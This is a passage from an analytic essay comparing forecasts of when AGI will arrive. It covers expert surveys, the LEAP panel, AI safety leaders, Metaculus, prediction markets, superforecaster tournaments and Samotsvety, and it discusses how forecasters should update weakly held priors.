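*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that used a slightly easier standard. The 296 researchers surveyed estimated when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks, rather than all of them. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2060, practically the same as for HLMI in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Respondents may have been answering a general question about human-level AI without paying much attention to the exact threshold.

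Experts' answers differ greatly depending on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. The next table gives Adamczewski's summary of the median answers in 2023, before curve fitting.

| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |
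| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |

When asked in what year the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 50%, people typically named a year 20 years away. When asked how likely HLMI was by a given year, people typically said 30% for 20 years away and 50% for 40 years away. The two groups were random halves of the same population, so the difference comes from how the question was asked. Nobody knows which version gives more accurate answers, and AI Impacts combines the answers to both.

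### The 69-year gap

Full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the combined forecasts placed it 77 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual gave inconsistent answers.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, but that difference can't plausibly explain the whole gap between the forecasts. The forecast probability by 2047 is 50% for HLMI and only about 17% for FAOL. If disruption alone accounted for this, respondents would have to believe there was about a two-thirds chance of a war or other disaster derailing AI before then.

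The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about surgery will probably expect full automation to take longer. The HLMI group did not answer these questions first. But the combined forecast for surgeons and the one for AI researchers were also later than the forecast for HLMI, even though each covers a single occupation. Asking about jobs instead of tasks therefore seems to produce later forecasts even when the question doesn't cover every job.

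Thinking about specific jobs should help people notice obstacles to automation, which is a reason to take the FAOL answers seriously, but it helps less if they pick the wrong jobs. Asked which occupation would be automated last, respondents most often chose computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). AI has since made some of its fastest progress in programming and mathematics.

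Another question in the same survey supports the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median answer would imply human-level performance after 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is only a rough check, because human-level performance in many research areas would not guarantee that machines could do every task.

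Adamczewski responds to the gap by combining both sets of answers, which gives 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely about 2048, with a quarter of them giving less than 1% and another quarter giving more than 60%. He also found that others had reported the HLMI result far more widely than the FAOL result. Combining the two is fairer than quoting only one, but averaging inconsistent answers does not remove the inconsistency. The 2047 date should carry little weight on its own.

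### LEAP's eighth wave

The LEAP panel's answers are more recent and use a more suitable definition of AGI, which compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional on non-physical work. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy on past questions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 on a different test of AGI.

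The experts' median of 2050 for AGI assumes that the panel will agree this century that AGI has arrived, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057. Assuming a constant hazard rate between the known dates gives 16% by 2036, 33% by 2046 and 68% by 2076.

These conversions are approximate because the median of a product is not usually the product of the medians. Consider three invented panellists:

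| Panellist | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the median answers gives 40%, but the median panellist's own probability is 28.5%. Multiplying medians could give a figure that is too high or too low, and calculating the size of the error would require the individual answers. The error would be smaller if the people most confident that AGI will arrive this century also expected it soonest.

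In the same wave, experts forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35% probability to an impact comparable to electricity, 24% to one comparable to agriculture and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans. The last two sum to 35% for an impact at least comparable to agriculture, while the converted AGI forecast for 2040 is only about 22%. The difference is partly because the impact figures are means and the AGI figures are medians. Experts may also think that AI could transform society while still failing LEAP's test in a few occupations.

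### AI safety leaders

People who work on AI safety give much earlier dates. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), the organisers asked attendees when AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy at lower cost than human workers. Among the 59 answers that respondents agreed to share, the median date for a 50% chance was 2033. The median date for a 25% chance was 2030, based on 48 answers.

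This definition includes physical jobs, so it is harder to meet than LEAP's in that respect. One respondent said their dates would be one to three years earlier for computer work alone. Yet 73% of respondents gave at least a 50% chance that it would be met by the end of 2035, while the converted LEAP forecast for that date is below 16%.

Half of the median dates fell between 2031 and 2036. The 59 people who gave them read the same research, know each other and attend the same events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from 59 independent people. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 is also much less likely to choose a career in AI safety. However, these 59 people have thought about the question, while only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive.

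### Surveys that do not give dates

Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey did not cover when AGI might arrive. AI companies change their methods as well as increasing computing power, so a researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI within ten years. The figure is also a share of respondents, not the probability that scaling will fail. Everyone in the majority could think scaling had a 30% chance of success, which is substantial, and still call success unlikely.

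In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is a preference rather than a forecast, but if governments acted on it, AGI could arrive later than implied by the HLMI answers, which were given on the assumption of no major disruption to science.

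### Who answers

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If people who expect AGI soon were more likely to answer, the survey's forecast dates would be too early. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering $50 and describing the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress. It also looked up public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents.

Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Neither difference clearly makes the forecast too early or too late. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those who had studied elsewhere. Correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would move the combined date slightly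 earlier.

These checks can't detect every difference in opinion, but non-response bias would have to be very large to matter as much as question wording. The choice of whom to invite probably matters more than non-response, since the AI safety leaders and the LEAP experts disagree so widely. Surveys can't settle which group is right, because the people who know the most about the subject were often drawn to it by their beliefs.

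### Forecasting skill

Researchers who know how to build AI do not necessarily know when others will improve it. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but three years later AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Researchers have also been too optimistic. When AI Impacts asked again about 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, they gave later dates for 15.

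One way to look for the best forecasters is to check who predicted recent progress most accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* tried this with people who had forecast AI test scores and other results for 2025. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant.

According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast from the same exercise was about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. The participants' median date for HLMI was 2030. Epoch AI's comparison shows that people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how much further AI must go to replace workers. A good one-year record is therefore weak evidence for a date in the 2030s, such as theirs, and even weaker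 evidence for one in the 2070s.

### Anchoring and confusing questions

People answering an unfamiliar question tend to rely on whatever numbers or examples are in front of them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Grace and colleagues report an extreme case from a survey that asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Seeing example odds of unlikely events lowered the graduates' estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude.

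*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites this effect, which was about 750,000-fold, to criticise an earlier LEAP question. The Institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 and asked panellists which would best match reality. Even the slow scenario described considerable progress, so a panellist who expected less had no suitable option. The objection is sound for that question but applies less to the AGI question in the eighth wave, where panellists could give any probability, including zero.

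Another problem with the scenario question was that the Institute at first misreported the answers. Panellists predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best match, but the Institute reported that the average expert gave that scenario a 23% chance. A panellist who was certain that 77% of the panel would choose "moderate" and 23% "rapid" would answer 23% for "rapid" while giving it no chance of being the most popular choice. The Institute corrected its report after criticism. In the eighth wave, it avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

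The 750,000-fold effect is a poor guide to the likely size of the error in forecasts of AGI dates, because it involved members of the public estimating tiny probabilities. The differences within AI Impacts' own data are more relevant. Asking about occupations instead of tasks lowers the forecast for 2036 from about 31% to 9%, a factor of more than three.

### Answers that AI overtakes within months

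Several LEAP forecasts quickly went out of date. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. A model matched the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's white paper, reports a 60% forecast that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI did so in 2026.

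In the eighth wave, the median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts also gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. AI had already reached eight hours by November 2026, according to the rough estimate used earlier for GPT-6 Astra.

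These errors are a good reason to think the panel's AGI dates are too late, but not to discard them. An expert might underestimate progress on programming tasks and still be right that AI will take decades to master sales or management. The experts also seem slow to change their minds. Over the nine months between the first and eighth waves, their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

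### Probabilities for 2036, 2046 and 2076

The table assumes a constant hazard between the dates each survey provides, and after the last one for the AI safety leaders.

| Survey | Milestone | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | HLMI | 31% | 49% | 67% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | FAOL | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| Adamczewski, using 2023 answers | HLMI and FAOL combined | 11% | 19% | 54% |
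| LEAP experts, 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 16% | 33% | 68% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 22% | 38% | 67% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | AI can automate over 90% of roles | 67% | 91% | Over 99% |

Some of these figures need adjusting. The HLMI forecast included a chance of about 8% that HLMI would arrive by the end of 2026. Removing that chance lowers the probability for 2036 from 31% to 25%. The superforecasters' 22% is probably a few points too high, because it is based on a single date in 2047 and the experts' answers suggest that the chance of arrival in a given year, if it hasn't happened yet, rises over time. The AI safety leaders gave no dates beyond their medians, so all three of their figures are extrapolations. Many people with early medians still see a considerable chance of a long delay, as Lifland did for the Automated Coder.

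The LEAP experts' row is the best starting point for strong AGI, because its definition is the closest and the answers are recent. The panel's forecast for eight-hour tasks appears to have been four years too late. Moving all its forecasts four years earlier is a crude way to allow for faster progress since the survey, and gives probabilities of about 22% by 2036, 40% by 2046 and 71% by 2076.

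## What forecasting platforms and superforecasters say

Forecasting sites and skilled forecasters have put the probability of AGI by 2036 anywhere from about 3% to about 75%. The highest figure comes from users of the forecasting site Metaculus in mid-2026, and the lowest from superforecasters who had just finished a tournament in 2022. Most of these groups have since underestimated AI progress, but a good record over one or two years is weak evidence of who is right about the next twenty.

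### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus users give a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution over possible dates for a question about timing. Metaculus says it publishes the median forecast, with more weight on recent ones, so one extreme forecaster has little influence. But a median does not correct a bias that most users share, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who forecast AGI on Metaculus are unusually keen on AI.

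Metaculus users compete for points. The site's *Scores FAQ* describes a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the user gave to what happened. Someone who was 99% sure and wrong scores −4.6, and someone who was 99.9% sure and wrong scores −6.9. As with the Brier score, honest forecasts earn the best score on average.

Metaculus averages each user's score over the whole period a question is scheduled to stay open. If the event happens early, the score for the remaining time is zero. Without this rule, users could cheat on a question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 by forecasting nearly 100% at the start, when only a "yes" can settle the question, and lowering their forecasts near the end.

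This rule makes the reward for a good AGI forecast very small. The main AGI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. If AGI arrives in November 2030, the question will have run for 6% of its scheduled life. The best possible score at any moment is 183, so a perfect forecast held from the first day would earn about 10 points. A perfect forecast on a yes-or-no question that runs its full course earns almost 100. Users therefore have little reason to keep their AGI forecasts up to date, though they have no reason to lie in them.

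### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. This works well for an election next month but badly for a question about 2076, because traders cannot use their money until the market settles.

Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance by 2036, could earn 5% a year elsewhere and gets no interest from the market. A 50% chance of $1 in ten years is worth 31 cents today. The trader will buy "yes" only below 31 cents, and "no" only if "yes" costs more than 69 cents. At any price in between, the trader does nothing, so the price could be badly wrong without anyone correcting it. If the trader gives the same 50% chance for later dates, the range is 19 to 81 cents for AGI by 2046 and 4 to 96 cents for AGI by 2076. Traders can also sell early, but then they are betting partly on what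 other traders will think later.

The best-known real-money markets avoid this problem by covering only a few years, but they concern an announcement by OpenAI rather than AGI itself. The Information reported that in late 2025 Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year at 11 to 15%. In spring 2026, prices on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* implied a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These prices are poor evidence about strong AGI, even for the years they cover, because OpenAI could announce AGI prematurely to impress investors, or never announce it because a rival built it first.

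Manifold uses play money, so its traders forgo no interest on their stakes but also risk nothing of value. The Information reported that they thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The mean date on Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the main Metaculus question, was also 2036, so the median was probably earlier.

### The two AGI questions on Metaculus

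The easier question is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). It requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human
- answer questions about ambiguous sentences that take common sense to understand
- score as well as a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, using images of the exam pages
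- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

This falls far short of strong AGI, since a system could do all four and still be useless in any job. It is stricter in one respect, because it includes Atari games, which a very good AI lawyer would not need to play. Someone must also test the system and announce the result, which could take years if no company is interested in the question.

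Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges send text, images and audio and try hard to expose it as a machine. It must also answer expert-level questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car.

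The robot requirement makes this question harder to satisfy than a definition of strong AGI that excludes physical work. But as 80,000 Hours points out, the question doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The Turing test's two hours of conversation are too short to tell whether an AI would do well in a job for a year, and an AI that was better than any accountant might fail by answering too quickly. Strong AGI could therefore come before or after the question resolves.

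The table shows how the forecasts have moved. Some of the dates in the first column are approximate.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI, median | General AI, 25% | General AI, median | General AI, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | About 2070 | – |
| October 2022 | 2028 | – | 2040 | – |
| Late 2024 | December 2026 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 |
| Early 2025 | – | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
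| October 2025 | October 2027 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| February 2026 | – | 2029 | 2033 | – |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The median forecast date for general AI moved later by three years during 2025 and then earlier by more than two years. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved in much the same way. The two groups probably did not revise their forecasts independently, because they follow the same news.

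Between late 2024 and mid-2026, Metaculus's median date for general AI moved only 14 months earlier, but the date by which users considered it 75% likely moved six and a half years earlier. Users mostly lowered the probability they gave to a long delay. Over the same period, the median for weakly general AI moved nine months later, even though AI improved greatly. Either the Turing test and Atari game required by that question are harder than they look, or nobody has run the tests.

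Metaculus users have also forecast how AGI would affect employment. Their median forecast is that 39.7% of Americans will be in work five years after AGI, compared with about 60% in recent years. Only 28 people answered, but they evidently expected AGI to matter more than a machine that can only chat and build model cars.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. They made forecasts alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The organisers then took the median of each group's forecasts.

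To avoid waiting until 2100 to pay the winners, the tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. This method rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. It encourages careful thought if everyone expects the others to think carefully too, but it does not penalize a mistake that everyone makes. A forecaster who is sure that the others are wrong must still predict their answer to score well.

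One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives these medians:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only five AI experts answered, so their row deserves little weight. Bostrom could also judge that AGI exists before or after strong AGI arrives, depending on what he counts as general intelligence.

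The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on the question. Interpolating between their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 50% chance that Bostrom would agree by 2070 that AGI exists. In a survey soon afterwards, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world as profoundly. That is a harder standard than strong AGI, but the survey also didn't reward accuracy or have forecasters work in teams. Even within that survey, 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within about 50 years, while only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070.

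These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours notes that the superforecasters' predictions about the growth of training compute had already proved wrong. In 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel answered a different question and gave AGI about a 22% chance by 2036, compared with the 7% implied by the 2022 figures.

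### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with an excellent record, mostly on questions about politics and technology that were settled within a year. Its members discuss a question, forecast individually and average the results. Their main incentive when forecasting for 2100 is their reputation, because they are not paid according to how accurate such a forecast turns out to be.

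In 2022 the Samotsvety team gave AGI a 32% chance within twenty years and 73% by 2100. After meeting again in January 2023, it gave 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). Its members' average dates were 2026 for a 10% chance of AGI, 2041 for 50% and 2164 for 90%. Some later accounts wrongly present those three dates as a forecast from January 2026.

The team described its earlier figures as "a bit lower", but the new forecast implies about a 52% chance of AGI by late 2042, up from 32%. Members said they had spent more time thinking about AGI and using the latest AI systems. They also now relied less on Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors, and more on imagining how AI would progress from year to year.

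The 2164 date is too early as a summary of the team's views because the average leaves out two of the eight forecasters. Those two thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever being built, so their probabilities never reached 90%. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median of all eight is 2225. The average 50% date, 2041, is slightly too late because two members gave 2050 and 2060. The median was 2038.

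Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. The team told its members to follow the spirit of this definition, because judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very valuable. Neither this test nor the Metaculus test involves long projects, but only the Metaculus test requires a robot.

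### Probabilities for 2036, 2046 and 2076

The table's figures for the 2022 and 2023 forecasts are based on a constant hazard rate between the published dates, with the probability of AGI before the end of 2026 removed. The follow-up survey gave only one date, so its row uses a single hazard rate throughout.

The Metaculus row's probabilities for 2046 and 2076 depend on a guess about the years after 2036. In early 2025, users assigned a 25% probability to dates after April 2038 and 1.7% to dates after 2199, which is close to the Pareto shape described earlier. The table uses the same kind of tail for the mid-2026 forecast. Assuming a constant hazard rate instead would raise the probabilities to 92% by 2046 and over 99% by 2076.

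| Source | Milestone | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | General AI, with a robot | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Manifold, late 2025 | AGI | About 50% | – | – |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | Demanding Turing test | 36% | 53% | 71% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | AGI | 18% | 31% | 57% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 7% | 17% | 56% |
| Same tournament, follow-up survey | AI can cheaply replace all labour | 3% | 6% | 14% |

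The Metaculus forecast is the most recent, but its users chose to forecast AGI and will earn almost nothing for being right, so it is better evidence of what well-informed enthusiasts think than of the probability of strong AGI. The 2023 Samotsvety forecast comes from people with a better forecasting record, but they made it before nearly all the progress in coding agents and mathematics.

### How forecasts since 2022 have scored

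By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
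| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The same improvements in language models produced all four results, so they are far from independent. Counted as one result of average strength, they favour the experts' view of AI by less than 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

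The same people were too optimistic about green technology, expecting far more carbon capture and much cheaper green hydrogen by 2024 than actually occurred, so their mistake about AI did not come from a general tendency to doubt new technology. Open Philanthropy had already found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on AI tests.

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. In the 2025 exercise that Epoch AI scored, 421 mostly junior forecasters gave a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model got 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on one programming test (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Their largest miss was the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they put at $16 billion and which reached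 $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, but even from the correct figure, the growth of two to three times a year that many of them expected would have been too slow.

The widest comparison is by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He took forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself, and checked them against about 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Many came from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. Some of the results were:

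| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
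| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, but only slightly. Todd estimates that developments these leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He was as wrong as almost everyone else about the mathematics problem, which he had given a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027.

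He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly assumed that it would partly slow down again. He also misread low test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, so an equal improvement from 10% would raise the score to almost 20%, not 12%.

Todd's comparison is informal, with no overall measure of accuracy such as a Brier score, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. Company leaders also tend to make vague statements rather than give probabilities, which makes it easier to judge them generously afterwards. But the errors are so large, and so often in the same direction, that a stricter method probably wouldn't reverse the main result. Most forecasters, including Todd, made one important correct prediction, that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment.

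### From two years to twenty

Trusting whoever has been most accurate recently still leaves a very wide range of dates for AGI. For company leaders, this approach means multiplying the time they predict by one to three. According to 80,000 Hours, they were saying in January 2025 that AGI was two to five years away. The adjusted range is two to fifteen years, or 2027 to 2040, and that assumes the correction still works over such a long period.

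Forecasts of slower progress are also hard to correct. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to take until 2030 to master FrontierMath, but it nearly did so in 13 months, about five times as fast. The LEAP experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, about 24 years away when they made it. If progress towards AGI is also five times as fast as expected, AGI will arrive around 2031, but if it is only one and a half times as fast, AGI will arrive around 2042. Mathematics has been one of AI's strongest areas, so a factor of five is probably far too high for sales or management, but nobody has a comparable record for those.

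The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. This does not directly test forecasts of AGI dates, but estimates of existential risk involve many of the same judgments. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the rule either.

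Strong AGI is not a point on an existing trend, so forecasters cannot date it by extending the trend without making a further judgment. Recent forecasting errors are a good reason to distrust anyone who gives AGI a tiny chance by 2036 because they expect AI to improve slowly, but a much weaker reason to reject a forecast of 2050 from someone who expects rapid progress on tests and slow progress in most jobs.

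Waiting for more results may not help much in deciding between the AI experts' forecasts and the superforecasters'. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including the one about Bostrom. The experts gave a 9% chance that he will affirm AGI by then, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

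## How far a weakly held prior should move

A 10% probability of AGI by 2036 can be a settled view or a rough guess that its holder expects to revise within a year. The holder should accept the same bets today in either case, but new evidence should move the rough guess much further. Laplace's rule gives 12% by 2036 and Davidson's framework gives 4%, while some forecasts that use current evidence exceed 70%, so the right estimate depends heavily on how firmly one should hold the lower figures.

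### Two people who both say 10%

Suppose Ana and Luis are forecasting how many of ten office occupations AI will master by 2030. Both expect a success rate of 10%, but neither is sure of it, so each spreads their probability over the possible rates with a beta distribution. Its two settings work like counts of imaginary successes and failures. Ana's are 1 and 9, and Luis's are 10 and 90, which give the same mean of 10%. Ana's 80% interval runs from about 1% to 23%, while Luis's runs from about 6% to 14%.

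When results arrive, each of them adds the real counts to the imaginary ones:

new estimate = (imaginary successes + real successes) ÷ (imaginary trials + real trials)

If AI masters five of the ten occupations, Ana's estimate for the next one rises to 6/20, or 30%, and Luis's to 15/110, or 13.6%. Ana holds her prior weakly, because it is worth only ten observations, while Luis's is worth a hundred. Philosophers call a credence like Luis's resilient.

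A wide forecast can still be resilient to new evidence. Someone who is certain that AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each year has an 80% interval from about 10 to 230 years, but another decade without AGI would not change their estimate of the yearly chance.

### From 10% to 40%

AGI arrives only once, so nobody can count successes. What forecasters can do is compare hypotheses about how AI will progress.

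Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to fast progress and 90% to slow progress, and then sees evidence that is six times as likely if progress is fast. The odds of fast progress rise from 1:9 to 6:9, which raises its probability to 40%. If AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2036 under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress, the overall probability that it arrives by then rises from 16% to 34%.

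Another forecaster could start at the same 16% and not move. They might think AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, and that the chance of someone having it by 2036 is 16% however quickly test scores rise. If two forecasters start with the same probability and only one moves, they must disagree about how strongly the evidence favours AGI by 2036.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that his forecasts from early 2025 often fell halfway between the fast trend of 2024 and the slower one before it. That was sensible at first, but results should then have moved the forecasts quickly towards one trend or the other. Todd says he had made this correction by the end of 2025.

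The prior still matters after strong evidence. If evidence is six times as likely when AGI will arrive by 2036 as when it won't, it raises Davidson's prior of 4% to about 21% and Laplace's 12% to about 46%, but it raises a prior of 1 in 10,000 to only 6 in 10,000.

Sometimes the evidence counts against all of a forecaster's hypotheses. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated in November. Suppose the forecasters had set aside a 10% probability that the model was badly wrong, and that the speed-up had a 50% chance of occurring if it was. The result would then have raised the probability that the model was badly wrong from 10% to at least 58%. A forecaster who sets aside no probability for this possibility cannot update towards it after such a surprise.

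### Changes a forecaster can foresee

A credence today should equal the average of the credences its holder might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example above, suppose the evidence has a 60% chance of appearing if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow, which gives it a 15% chance overall. If it appears, the probability of fast progress rises to 40%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 4.7%. The weighted average is 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 4.7%, which equals the original 10%.

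A forecaster with a weakly held prior can expect it to move a long way, but should not expect it to rise or fall on average. If a forecaster's estimate is 10% today and they expect it to average 20% by next spring, they already have reason to say 20% and should raise the estimate now.

A probability can be likely to fall even when its expected change is zero. Suppose AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. The probability that it arrives within ten years is then 9.6%. After one year, there is a 99% chance that the probability for the same date will have fallen to 8.6%, and a 1% chance that AGI will have arrived, making the probability 100%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 9.6%, so regular small falls are not a sign of a mistake.

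The AI Futures Project opened its April 2026 update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" It had moved its forecasts to later dates in 2025, and has moved them to earlier dates three times since. Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence of bias, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Todd's finding that nearly every group underestimated AI is better evidence. Anyone who expects the next surprise to be faster progress again should move their forecast earlier now.

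The LEAP panel's revisions look more balanced. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that over nine months, 15% of the panellists who answered twice raised their rating of AI's impact by more than one level on a ten-level scale, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The other 74% moved by one level or less, which may be too little given how much AI improved in that time.

### A range in place of a number

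People who think the evidence doesn't support any single number can hold an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities such as every value from 1% to 18%. Open Philanthropy gives that range for Davidson's framework.

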